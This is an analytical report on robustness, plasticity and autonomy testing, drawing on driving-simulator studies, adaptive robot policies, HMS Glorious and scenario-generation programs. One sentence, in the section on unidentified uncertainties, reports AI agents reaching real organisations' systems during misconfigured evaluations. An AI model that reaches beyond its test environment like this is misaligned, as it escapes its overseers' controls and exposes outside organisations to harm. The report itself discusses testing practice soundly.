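Whitacre and Axel Bender, of the Australian defence science organisation, had earlier found a similar effect in simulated networks of genes and proteins. Shifting spare capacity through a chain of overlapping parts, which they call networked buffering, could roughly double a system's robustness to each kind of disturbance they tested.

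The evidence supports the mechanism, but it all comes from simulations by the people who proposed the idea. Their redundant fleets were also an extreme case, because no two vehicles were allowed to share exactly one task, and few real organisations have such a rule. The advantage over an ordinary mixed fleet is probably smaller.

The simulations also leave out the cost of designing new vehicles and the savings from buying in bulk, as Whitacre and colleagues acknowledge. An army that buys a hundred identical trucks gets a lower price, needs fewer kinds of spare part and can train its mechanics once. In one set of runs, though, only 20% of the vehicles could depart from the redundant design, and the fleet still became considerably more robust. A planner might therefore get much of the benefit by changing a small share of the fleet.

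Overlap also makes a fleet harder to manage. The simulated vehicles chose their tasks one after another, and the degenerate fleets sometimes needed many more adjustments before they settled. Most of the improvement came from the first few adjustments, so a dispatcher who stopped early would lose little.

### What robustness and flexibility cost

A robust option costs more at the start, whether or not the difficult conditions occur. A plastic option is less expensive at first but costs more later if it has to be changed. Maier and colleagues warn that fixed plans become more conservative, and so more expensive, as they have to cover a wider range of conditions.

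Suppose R costs 8 units more than Q, and the agency cares only about passing and expects to need at most one kit. Let h be the cost of staying ready to refit Q, c the price of the kit, L the harm done while the agency waits for it, and p the chance of needing it. Q is cheaper on average if

h + p(c + L) < 8

With h = 2, c = 10 and L = 5, the agency should buy Q if p is below 40%. If waiting did no harm, L would be zero and the limit would rise to 60%. If waiting made a clinic lose its patients, L might be 500 and the limit would fall to about 1.2%.

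Dyson and Oliveira's electricity firm shows that calculations like this can be very sensitive to probabilities and discount rates. They first used the firm's own estimates of a 40% chance of high electricity prices and a 70% chance of high gas prices. Buying a coal plant immediately was worth £36 million. Waiting two years for a government policy document was worth £76 million, because the firm could then invest only if electricity prices were high. The flexibility to wait was therefore worth £40 million.

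They then valued the same project as a real option. This method applies the mathematics of financial options to physical investments, using probabilities inferred from market prices instead of the firm's own estimates. The chance of high electricity prices became 52.3% and the chance of high gas prices 42.9%, and the discount rate fell from the firm's 15% to a risk-free 5%. Buying a gas plant immediately was now worth £914 million, more than the £836 million from waiting, so the option to wait had no value.

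The best choice therefore depended on the method: waiting under the firm's own probabilities, gas under the real-options calculation, and coal under Rosenhead's count. The market probabilities were not fully objective either, because Dyson and Oliveira derived them from the share price of a single company, British Energy, and from assumptions about how far that price would move if electricity or gas became more expensive.

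An organisation may also be less able to change than its equipment. Maier and colleagues note that a change can be technically easy but have serious financial or institutional consequences. For example, if the agency's donors approve spending once a year, the agency may have to wait eleven months for the money to buy a kit that takes two days to fit.

The relief agency also needs the kits to be on sale when it wants them. If Q's manufacturer goes out of business in the third year, Q will again pass only four conditions. The agency could guard against this by buying both kits with the drone, but then it would be paying for robustness at the start.

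## Applying scenario spaces to autonomous systems

In the earlier tests, the relief agency adapted its drones by fitting kits between flights. An autonomous drone would have to do some of the adapting itself, in the air and perhaps out of radio contact. In his talk on such machines, Pincombe defines autonomy as the ability of an organism or system, within its social context, to operate under unpredictable future states of its environment.

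### Autonomy as plasticity

Reid sets a stricter standard, under which a machine is autonomous only to the extent that it shows plasticity. He defines plasticity as the ability to cope with future conditions that nobody predicted, including some that nobody could have predicted. By this standard, he said, the number of autonomous systems ready for military operations was "precisely zero".

He develops the definition in a chapter of *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Scholz and Reid, 2018). It requires more than acting without human control, because many machines that do so work only where their owners keep the surroundings predictable, which armies can rarely do. For example, a warehouse robot that follows painted lines needs no driver, but it may fail if someone leaves a ladder on the line.

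Reid seems to use "plasticity" more broadly than Pincombe does when he compares options. If a drone flew through an unforeseen storm without changing anything, Pincombe would call it robust, but Reid would probably call it plastic as well.

Reid also distinguishes unpredicted events from unpredictable ones. A drone's designers may never have thought about smoke from burning tyres, but they could have. He thinks that no computer can handle unpredictable events in general, and that handling unpredicted ones within acceptable limits will be enough in practice.

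Reid suggests a test of plasticity based on runs in random sequences. The longest run of heads is usually about ten in a thousand tosses of a fair coin and about twenty in a million, so it grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses. A machine that wrongly assumes the coin always lands heads can therefore look competent for a while. Reid argues that if a machine survives in a strongly unpredictable environment for much longer than this logarithm, it must be doing more than exploiting a stretch that happens to fit its assumptions. The test would be hard to apply because no finite record can prove that a real environment is unpredictable in the required mathematical sense.

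Survival is also a low standard, since a drone that is never used will survive most things. Plasticity mainly covers persistence, one of three themes of autonomy listed in the introduction to the same book, which Reid co-wrote. The other two are agency and action, and the introduction describes action as using a capability to achieve an intent, given awareness of the situation.

Wheeler (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy*, a report from the same Australian defence organisation, assesses autonomy by four factors: the system's technical specification, the complexity of its mission, the context in which people use it, and their trust in it. Reid's definition covers part of the context but little of the mission's difficulty or whether anyone should delegate it to a machine. Wheeler also points out that the law makes little distinction between automated and autonomous systems. Both are machines that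 relieve people of decisions, and people remain responsible for what the machines do.

Reid says that his definition does more to rule out what is not autonomous than to describe what is. It gives a buyer good reason to distrust a machine that has worked only in orderly surroundings, but the buyer still has to specify what the machine should achieve.

### How much autonomy a mission needs

Pincombe asks what minimum autonomous capabilities we need in certain circumstances; how we identify, evaluate and prioritise capabilities; and what the maximum bounds are on the autonomy of various systems. He doesn't answer these questions in his slides, but he mentions that work was under way to find the dimensions for using autonomous systems in disaster relief, so the relief agency can serve as an example.

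The minimum capability a drone needs varies across the scenario space. When the radio link is good, a pilot can choose where to land, so the drone only has to hold its course. If the link fails in severe weather, the drone has to navigate, find a safe landing site and decide when to turn back. If an agency gave every drone all these abilities, it would pay for some that its pilots already have.

To prioritise capabilities, the agency should compare how many more conditions different sets of capabilities let the drone handle. Counting the conditions added by one capability at a time can mislead, because some capabilities only help in combination. Suppose a drone can handle four conditions, and the agency could add the ability to navigate alone or to choose a landing site. In three other conditions, the drone needs the first ability to reach the village and the second to land there. Each ability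 would therefore add no conditions by itself, even though the two together would add three.

"Maximum bounds" could mean the most a machine is able to do or the most its owners should allow. In the second sense, the agency might forbid a drone to enter an airport's airspace, or to drop a parcel where it can't tell whether anyone is below. When a mission needs more autonomy than the agency will allow, the agency should not fly the drone without a person in control, even if the drone would usually succeed on its own.

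### Software can take the test itself

Pincombe treats a scenario space as a set of variables that analysts can feed into a function. A software agent is already such a function, so they can test it directly. A physical agent needs a model, and building the model can introduce errors. If f(s) is the real machine's performance in scenario s, analysts who use a model measure a different function, f̂(s), and hope it is close to f(s).

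The distinction is less clear when a program's actions affect its later inputs. Analysts can test a program that sorts requests for medicine by feeding it last year's requests. But a program that flies a drone changes what the camera records next, so analysts need a simulated world to test even the genuine program. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) cites evidence that tests on fixed inputs and tests with this feedback can give different results about which inputs cause failures.

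A simulation model that is more forgiving than the real world produces false confidence, because the machine passes in simulation and then fails on the road. A model that is harsher than the real world, or simply wrong, produces false alarms, and engineers spend weeks fixing a fault that exists only in the simulator.

### How engineers test automated driving

Automated driving is the most developed example of this kind of testing. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real-world trials, and their virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria. A system must drive at least as well as a competent human. WAM reported that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, but an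 official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to take effect in January 2027.

Engineers start by defining the operating conditions, called the operational design domain. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) says the domain usually covers road types, traffic, environmental factors such as weather and lighting, and geographical limits. It bounds the scenario space. Standards bodies have tried to standardize these descriptions, and *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) cites a British taxonomy, PAS 1883, and a specification in the ISO series on test scenarios.

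A manufacturer can make its car look more robust by choosing an easier domain. If the domain excludes snow, failures in snow no longer count against the car, but the car still needs a way to detect when snow begins. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest either warning the operator near the edge of the domain, though the edge may be hard to detect, or designing for a margin beyond the expected conditions. They also ask whether performance declines gracefully just outside the domain, and say that how to validate a domain is still an open research question.

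Next, engineers turn the domain into dimensions. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes four levels of scenario, which it traces to the PEGASUS project. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". An abstract scenario expresses this in a form a computer can process. A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a walking speed of 0.5 to 3 metres per second and a distance of 10 to 60 metres. A concrete scenario sets exact values, such as 1.4 metres per second at 22 metres, and this is what the simulator runs.

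Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, say that there is still no structured process for turning a list of conditions into concrete tests and that completeness is only theoretical. They divide the domain into much narrower ones, generate tests for obstacle detection in each, and score the outcome as a crash or a safe stop. The narrower domains are easier to search, but engineers still have to decide where to divide the original one.

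Testers then have to sample the ranges and judge how much they have covered. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes situation coverage, which records the situations already tested and how often. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work that treats meaningful coverage as an unsolved problem, even with combinatorial methods such as the covering arrays described earlier. Full coverage of walking speed and distance doesn't show how the car will respond to factors left out of the tests, such as whether the pedestrian is pushing a bicycle.

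When a car fails in a simulation, engineers need to know whether the car or the simulator is at fault. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running the same case in three simulators. The method treats a failure as a genuine defect if it occurs in all three, and as a product of the simulator if it occurs in only some. This should remove many false alarms. But the simulators may share a mistake, and the method would discard a real defect if only one simulator were realistic enough to expose it.

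### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the engineers draw 300 test cases at random and the car passes all of them. By the earlier formula for random tests, a car that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n clean runs, this upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large, so 3,000 clean runs would lower it to about 0.1%.

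A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the engineers then fixed the fault and reran the same cases, a perfect score wouldn't bring the limit back to 1%, because they would have adjusted the software to those cases. They would need a new random sample.

The limit also applies only to the distribution from which the engineers drew the cases. Suppose rain falls in 5% of that distribution, so 15 of the 300 runs are wet. Fifteen clean runs on their own show only that the failure rate in rain is below

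1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%

A car with a failure rate below 1% over the year could fail nearly one trip in five during the monsoon. Engineers can detect this by testing another 300 cases, all in rain, but only if they have thought to treat rain as a separate condition.

By the same arithmetic, manufacturers can't rely on road tests alone. If human drivers caused one fatal crash every 150 million kilometres, an automated car would have to drive about 450 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show that it was at least as safe. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues also says that hundreds of millions of kilometres would be necessary, and that a software change can require new evidence.

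Engineers can run that many tests in simulation, but the limit then describes failures in the simulator. To apply it to the road, they have to know how often simulated and real results agree.

### One small car, four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured this agreement with a small car, a camera, a depth sensor and a simulated copy of all three. They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other used separate components to find obstacles with the depth sensor, plan a path and follow it.

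Each system drove in up to four set-ups:

- **Simulation.** The car, its sensors and its surroundings were all virtual.
- **Simulated sensors.** A real car moved around the room, but the driving system received only simulated images or depth data.
- **Mixed reality.** A real car used its real sensors, and the computer added virtual objects to the data.
- **Real world.** Everything was real.

In the easiest scenario, with obstacles on straight sections, neither system failed in any set-up. A harder scenario put one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third used a different room with a new track and a cluttered background. The table gives the number of runs that ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving the lane.

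| System and scenario | Real world | Simulation | Simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, obstacles near a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

The simulator predicted a problem with the camera system near the bend that didn't occur, and failed to predict one that did occur in the new room. It also overestimated the depth-sensor system's performance near the bend. Engineers therefore couldn't correct its results by assuming that it always overestimated or always underestimated performance.

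To find out why the depth-sensor system failed, the team gave the system's planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the fault was in how the system perceived obstacles. The fault had not shown up in simulation because the simulator supplied unrealistically clean data.

The simulated car also travelled about 30% further than the real one at the same throttle settings. The real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right, while the simulated car's was about 0.98 metres in both directions. The model had no dimension for turning direction, and an engineer who compared only right turns would have thought the steering fairly accurate.

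Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row, which is encouraging but rests on very few runs. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The evidence for a difference between simulation and reality is somewhat stronger. If the depth-sensor system had been equally likely to fail in both, all four failures would have fallen among the real runs only about 4% of the time. All the tests took place indoors, and a result from a small car may not hold for a full-sized one. Mixed reality also needs a physical vehicle for every run, so it can't replace simulation for testing millions of cases.

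In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Of these studies, 76% tried to reduce the gap, but only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. They warn that making one part of a simulation more realistic doesn't show that simulated and physical tests will lead to the same conclusion.

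### Choosing what to confirm on a real vehicle

Engineers can use a simulator to decide which physical tests are worth the risk. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) does this for J-turns, in which a car reverses and then spins round to drive forwards. A failed J-turn can roll the car over, so the team used simulation to find the least dangerous conditions, tested a real vehicle under them and compared the measurements.

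The real vehicle peaked at 5.6 metres per second, against 12.8 in simulation. On the same curve, the rate at which a car turns is proportional to its speed:

turning rate = speed × curvature

Even a perfect simulator would therefore have given a turning rate 2.3 times that of the real test. The team found that such rates carried over to the real vehicle only after a correction for speed, while measures of the path's shape carried over directly. The simulator also produced sharp sideways accelerations with hardly any body roll, which a real car can't do. The team suspected that the simulated suspension was too stiff.

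Testing where the risk is lowest protects the car and the people around it, but reveals less about the dangerous conditions where the simulator matters most. The speed correction may be accurate at 5.6 metres per second but not at 12.8, where the tyres could start to slide.

Engineers also have to physically test some of the cases that pass in simulation, because a simulator can miss real failures. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested changes to a robot's surroundings both in simulation and on a physical robot. The simulation exposed about 67% of the changes that caused physical failures. Another 28 changes looked harmless in simulation but sent the real robot out of bounds.

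If the 67% applied to the 300 clean runs, a limit of 1% in simulation would become about 1.5% in reality. But the share could be very different for another machine or other conditions, so engineers would have to measure it again.

### Learned policies that stay fixed or adapt

Many autonomous machines learn a policy, usually in simulation. A policy is a rule that turns what the machine observes into what it does. Engineers can train a policy to be robust or to adapt, much as the agency could buy a sturdy drone or one it could refit.

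For a robust policy, they vary the conditions during training and look for one fixed policy π with the best average score:

maximise over π: the average of J(π, s), with s drawn from P

Here J is the score, s is a set of conditions such as wind and load, and P is the distribution of conditions in training. A more cautious engineer could maximise the worst score instead of the average. In both cases the policy gets no estimate of the conditions it faces, so its behaviour has to work tolerably in all of them.

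An adaptive policy has an extra part, φ, which estimates the conditions from the recent history h of observations and actions. The policy then uses that estimate:

action = π(current observation, ŝ), where ŝ = φ(h)

The engineers train π and φ together to maximise the same average score. In principle, the best adaptive policy can't do worse than the best fixed one over the training conditions, because it could ignore its estimate.

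Suppose a crosswind pushes a drone left or right with a strength of 5. Each direction is equally likely, and the wind stays the same for the whole flight. The drone sets a correction each second, and its penalty for that second is the square of the remaining push. If it can't use its history, its best fixed correction is zero, which gives a penalty of 25 every second and 250 over ten seconds. An adaptive drone has a penalty of 25 in the first second, then works out the wind's direction from its drift and cancels the push, so its penalty is zero for the rest of the flight.

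Now suppose the drone meets gusts that change direction at random every second. The fixed policy still incurs a penalty of 25 a second. The adaptive policy keeps correcting for the previous gust, so half the time its penalty is zero, and half the time it doubles the push and its penalty is 100. Its average penalty is 50, twice that of the fixed policy. If its training had included gusts, it could have learned when not to rely on its estimate.

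Engineers have trained policies on varied conditions for about a decade. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues used a method called domain randomisation to show that a network trained only on simulated images with random colours and textures could locate real objects. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube by widening the range of simulated conditions whenever the hand performed well in the current range. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues trained a second program to design environments where the learner did much worse than another agent, which kept the tasks difficult but possible.

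Kumar, Fu and colleagues compared a fixed, robust policy with an adaptive one in *RMA* (2021), using a simulated four-legged robot. The test ranges for conditions such as friction and load extended slightly beyond those used in training. The robust policy succeeded in about 62% of trials and the adaptive one in about 74%. But the adaptive policy had come to depend on adaptation, and when the researchers switched adaptation off, its success rate fell to about 52%, below that of the robust policy.

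The 2025 tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues give more recent evidence about conditions outside the training range. They had trained the camera system on 50 laps of one room, with obstacles in various places. It passed all five real runs near the bend but failed all three in the new room, where it completed 37% of the track on average. The depth-sensor system failed half its runs near the bend but passed all three in the new room. A buyer who tested only in the original room would have chosen the camera system.

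The training had varied the obstacles' positions but not the background. The other system's depth sensor measured distance, not appearance, so the background didn't affect it. Neither system estimated its conditions and adapted to them, so the study doesn't show whether an adaptive policy would have coped with the new room. It does suggest that engineers can sometimes make an uncertainty harmless by choosing a sensor that the uncertain factor doesn't affect.

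Adapting can also be risky while the machine is still learning. *Trustworthy Autonomy Without Human Intervention in Uncertain Domains* (Ho, 2026) describes planning methods that control a system while learning how it moves, and that value actions for the information they provide. A drone might make a gentle turn to learn how its load affects the steering, which is sensible at 100 metres but not between two buildings. Ho's continuing work also requires the system to meet its safety limits with high probability, even while it is uncertain.

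She also distinguishes recognising a familiar failure from detecting that something is wrong without knowing what it is. An adaptive drone needs both abilities. If it has learned only about wind and load, it may mistake ice for a heavier load the first time it encounters it, and respond with high confidence to the wrong problem.

### Realism or unpredictability

Reid thinks most simulators are unsuitable for testing autonomy because their builders aim for high fidelity, or close resemblance to reality, and design them to eliminate the unexpected. Since resources are limited, he would give up some fidelity to get more unpredictability.

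Reid wants the unpredictability in scenarios to come from how the machines inside the simulation interact, and not only from random noise. For example, if ten drones each try to avoid the others over one small landing site, they may form a jam that no analyst wrote into the test. Reid says that people would still use models but would change what they choose to model. Analysts could then discover both tactics and scenarios that they would not have thought to script.

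A simple calculation supports him. Suppose an agency has 100 hours of computing time, and a realistic run takes an hour while a crude one takes a minute. If one set of conditions in a thousand causes a failure, 100 realistic runs have only about a 10% chance of finding one. In the same time, the agency could do 6,000 crude runs, which would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one failure even if the crude simulator reproduced only two-thirds of the real ones.

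But the calculation assumes that the crude simulator includes whatever causes the failure. If it gives the drone perfect information about every obstacle, no number of runs will reveal a fault in how the drone detects them. This problem occurred with the small car, whose simulator hid the faults that mattered because the sensor data were too clean. More virtual traffic would have made the simulation less predictable without exposing those faults.

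People who test automated cars fall between these extremes. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that they judge fidelity by the purpose of the test. They find perception especially difficult to simulate, because lighting, shadows and reflections are expensive to reproduce and errors in perception carry over into planning and control. A crude picture may be good enough to test whether ten drones block one another, but not whether a drone can see a wire.

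An agency could therefore search widely with a simple simulator, then repeat the suspicious cases in a realistic one and finally with a real drone. These repeat tests would expose false alarms. To find failures that the simple simulator can't produce, the agency also has to fly the real drone in a random selection of conditions that looked safe, at a height and over ground where a crash would hurt nobody.

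## Uncertainties that nobody identified

An option can pass every test in a scenario space and still fail because of something outside that space. Pincombe expects the biggest problems to come from critical variables that nobody has identified, and he warns that these variables threaten plastic options as well as robust ones.

Suppose the relief agency tests a drone in every combination of weather and communications, always in autumn. The drone passes, but in spring, eagles nesting along the route attack it and bring it down. Let V(x, z) be the drone's performance, where x stands for the weather and communications and z for the eagles' behavior. Every test had the same value of z, z₀, so the results describe only V(x, z₀). Another thousand autumn tests would give the agency a more precise estimate of V(x, z₀) but wouldn't show how the drone performs in spring.

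### Missing values, combinations and dimensions

A missing dimension is harder to fix than a missing value or combination, because nobody knows what to vary.

| What the tests left out | Example | What would have exposed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| A value outside the tested range | The agency tests wind up to 14 metres per second, then a storm brings 20 | Testing in stronger wind |
| A combination of tested values | The drone copes with cold, a headwind and a heavy load separately but not together | Testing all three at once |
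| A dimension | Eagles attack the drone in spring | Nothing on the agency's list |

A broad heading such as "threats" covers eagles only if someone using the list would have thought to fly the drone past a nest.

### The loss of HMS Glorious

Pincombe's example is the British aircraft carrier HMS Glorious. On 8 June 1940, she was heading for Scapa Flow, the fleet's base in Scotland, with two destroyers, after collecting fighter aircraft during the Allied evacuation of Norway. Two German battleships, Scharnhorst and Gneisenau, sank all three ships in the Norwegian Sea. Weir (2015), in *HMS Glorious*, reports that 1,519 people died and that only 40 men were still alive when Norwegian vessels found them nearly three days later.

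*The Sinking of HMS Glorious* (Doyle, 2004), a survivor's account published with details from the official enquiry, describes how unprepared the carrier was. She had no radar, no aircraft on patrol and none ready on the flight deck. Nobody was on watch in the crow's nest, although visibility was perfect. Some of her boilers were not connected, and only anti-aircraft shells were ready beside her guns. Admiral Pound, then head of the Navy, wrote that Glorious "seems to have forgotten that she was a Man o' War".

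It is less clear whether anyone had warned the Navy. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1999), Alan Beith MP cited Harry Hinsley, who had analysed German naval radio traffic at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, and later wrote the official history of wartime intelligence. According to Hinsley, Bletchley had repeatedly told the Admiralty that large German ships would probably leave the Baltic for Norwegian waters. He accepted that traffic analysis, which infers movements from signal patterns without reading the messages, was then untested, but he thought the Admiralty had no good reason not to send the fleet at least a qualified warning.

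The defence minister, John Spellar, replied that the last warning to circulate in the Admiralty had linked German ships in Norwegian waters to operations in the North Sea, nearly 1,000 miles south of where Glorious sank a day later. In a written answer in Hansard (2000), the ministry said it had found the daily intelligence summaries, which Hinsley himself had signed off. They reported more radio traffic, but experts at the time had attributed it to U-boats.

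Documents from 1940 are better evidence than a memory recalled more than fifty years later. However, the ministry was defending its own account, and it corrected what Hinsley had said on television, not what he had written in the official history. Spellar had also accepted that a warning about German ships existed, even if it pointed to the wrong sea. So the Navy probably had some sign that large ships were moving, but not a clear warning that they would attack where Glorious was.

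German battleships were a known variable, since the same two ships had fought a British battlecruiser off Norway in April. Glorious had destroyers to protect her from submarines and shells ready to use against aircraft, so her officers had thought about threats, but they seem to have assumed that no large surface ship was near.

Pincombe uses the case to illustrate the danger of variables that nobody has identified, but he also attributes the loss to the Navy ignoring intelligence and not posting lookouts. The second explanation fits the evidence better, so the Navy needed lookouts rather than a longer list of threats.

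Test results cannot show the effect of a factor that stays at z₀ in every test, whether testers knew about it and held it constant or never identified it. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had reached the systems of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. One interpretation, which goes beyond the disclosures, is that the testers had assumed the agents were isolated and so had not varied that condition.

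Planners can look for such factors by listing what stayed the same in every test. The agency might notice that all its flights took place in autumn, with the same pilot and from the same depot. It could then test in another season, even if it knew nothing about eagles.

### What tests share with regression

In Pincombe's view, tests of robustness and plasticity, like his expert surveys, share regression's weakness outside the range of the data. Suppose the agency measures the drone's range at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 °C and fits this line:

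range in km = 40 + 0.4 × temperature

The line should work well at 22 °C. At −10 °C it predicts 36 km, but the agency has no measurements anywhere near that temperature. Statisticians allow for this with a standard error that grows with distance from the data:

error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (T − T̄)² / Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

Here s is the typical scatter around the line, n is the number of measurements, T is the new temperature, and T̄ is the average of the measured temperatures Tᵢ. If s is 1 km, the error is 1.1 km at 20 °C and 2.2 km at −10 °C.

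But the formula is valid only if the line stays straight. If the battery fades faster below freezing and the real range at −10 °C is 25 km, the prediction is wrong by 11 km, five times the calculated error. Extrapolation can therefore be wrong by much more than the calculated error.

A missing variable causes trouble even inside the measured range. Suppose cold days are also windier, and the agency recorded only temperature. Each degree of cooling reduces the range by 0.2 km and brings 0.2 metres per second more headwind. Each extra metre per second of headwind costs 1 km. The fitted line will then attribute both effects to temperature:

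0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 km per degree

The line predicts well as long as cold and wind keep occurring together. But if the agency buys a heater that warms the battery by 10 °C, it will expect another 4 km and get only 2. A cold, calm day would also surprise the agency, even though the temperature and wind speed would each be within the range it had flown in.

### Whether plasticity extends further

Pincombe says we can only hope that an option remains plastic outside the tested range. He suggests that some ways of building in adaptability may also work for more extreme values of the known variables and, perhaps rarely, for other variables.

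Some evidence supports the more modest hope. The adaptive four-legged robot still outperformed the robust one in a test that went slightly beyond its training ranges. In simulations by Whitacre and colleagues, fleets with overlapping abilities also coped better with unplanned shifts in demand. But the tasks were already in the model, so this doesn't show that the fleets could cope with a new dimension.

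Whitacre and colleagues give a reason to expect some protection against unknown factors. If several parts do similar jobs but differ in structure, they tend to have different weaknesses, so one disturbance is less likely to disable them all. Suppose an unknown factor has a 30% chance of grounding any given drone design. If the agency buys three identical drones, the chance that all three are grounded is 30%. If it buys three different designs and the factor affects each independently, the chance is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

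The drones' chances of failing would rarely be independent, because all three fly. Eagles might ignore the largest drone, but a government ban on flying would ground all of them. Using a boat as well would protect the agency against both eagles and a ban.

Plasticity is more likely to help the agency cope with unknown variables if it comes from general resources held in reserve. A weather kit is useful only in bad weather, while cash, spare time and a good mechanic can help with many problems the agency has never considered. The agency still has to recognise the problem and respond in time.

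Researchers could test whether plasticity helps with unidentified uncertainties by hiding a known factor from the people who design the options. If experts had named six critical factors, one team could design options using five of them, and another could then test those options on the sixth. They would repeat this six times, hiding a different factor each time. If the options that adapted best to the five known factors also did best on the hidden one, plasticity would seem to transfer. The researchers would have to give every option the same budget, because otherwise the adaptable ones might do better only because they cost more.

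Even good results would leave some doubt, because experts would have identified all the hidden factors, and factors that nobody identifies may be different in kind.

### Applying shocks to a model

Pincombe leaves open whether an autonomous system could identify unknown critical variables. He suggests it might do so by trying to produce shocks in the options or in models of them.

Suppose the agency has a simulation of its deliveries with 200 adjustable quantities, and its scenarios vary only six. A program could vary the other 194 and see whether deliveries fail. It might find that the time a clinic takes to confirm a delivery is critical, though the agency had never treated it as a dimension. A drone waits for confirmation before leaving, and its battery drains meanwhile.

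The search can be quick if only one quantity matters. The program shocks all 194 at once, and if deliveries fail, it shocks half of them, then keeps halving the group that contains the quantity responsible. Eight halvings are enough, because 2⁸ is 256, which is more than 194. If two quantities cause a failure only in combination, halving may separate them and miss the failure, and checking every pair would take 18,721 tests.

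The program has found something the agency overlooked, but the delay was already in the model. It couldn't have found the eagles unless somebody had included birds in the simulation. It could remove a drone in mid-flight without specifying a cause, which would show how well the agency copes with losing one for any reason. That would help the agency prepare for the eagles but wouldn't identify them.

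### Computational red teaming

In red teaming, people play an opponent and try to defeat a plan. In computational red teaming, a program does some or all of this work by searching a model for actions that make the plan fail. In some versions, a second program improves the plan after each attack. Pincombe cites a 2011 review of computational red teaming by Abbass, Bender and colleagues.

A program can try attacks that an officer would dismiss as silly. If it controls a radio jammer and several decoy drones, it might find that a brief burst of jamming just before landing does more harm than an hour of it in mid-flight. That attack may be new to everyone involved, but it combines actions that the programmers supplied. The program can't find an attack that relies on bribing a warehouse keeper unless bribery is one of those actions.

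Such programs can also exploit mistakes in a model. If the simulated drones always land when their altitude reading is zero, the program may find a way to feed them a false zero over a lake. This could reveal that the real drones rely on a single altitude sensor, but an engineer might dismiss it as a bug. A person would still have to recognise the weakness as a critical uncertainty.

### Polyscene

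*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that writes whole scenarios. An analyst first defines the relevant facts, such as whether two countries are allied, and the events that can change them. Each event has conditions, so a country can't end an alliance it doesn't have. The analyst also specifies what the organisation cares about, which outcome it expects, and which drivers distinguish one scenario from another.

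The program then searches for every chain of events up to a chosen length. It rejects chains that contradict themselves, that change nothing the organisation cares about or that end in the expected outcome. It also rejects events that make no sense in the story. For instance, a country's action must serve one of its aims, respond to another country or lead to something that does. Finally, the program keeps one chain for each reachable combination of driver values.

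Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's problem in 1972. The drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out, which gives four outcomes. The program excludes the expected one, a united cartel at peace. When chains are limited to three events, it finds two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows. War with a divided cartel takes four events, so it appears only if the analyst raises the limit.

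The team then applied the program to six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Each of the 15 pairs of countries was a driver, either at war or not, which gives 32,768 combinations. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the program produced eight outcomes in about eight seconds on a laptop. Five contained one war and three contained two. The wars involved five of the 15 pairs, including all three that had gone to war by the start of 2026.

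If someone had picked five pairs at random, the chance of including all three would have been only

(5 × 4 × 3) / (15 × 14 × 13) = 2.2%

This is less impressive than it looks because many people in 2021 would have picked the same hostile pairs. The starting data came from before 2021, but the team chose the countries and wrote the rules later, when they could have known which wars had happened. They present the comparison as an illustration rather than a standalone test.

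In a second application, the program generated scenarios of disruptions to four shipping routes. The drivers were whether the route closed, whether shipping lines diverted, and whether a manufacturer had to stop production. For the Suez Canal, the scenarios included the March 2021 blockage and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the production stops that followed in January 2024.

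The drivers already included stopping production, but the program's rules didn't lead to a stop, even when the team allowed seven events. Including a dimension therefore doesn't ensure that a program will explore the values that matter.

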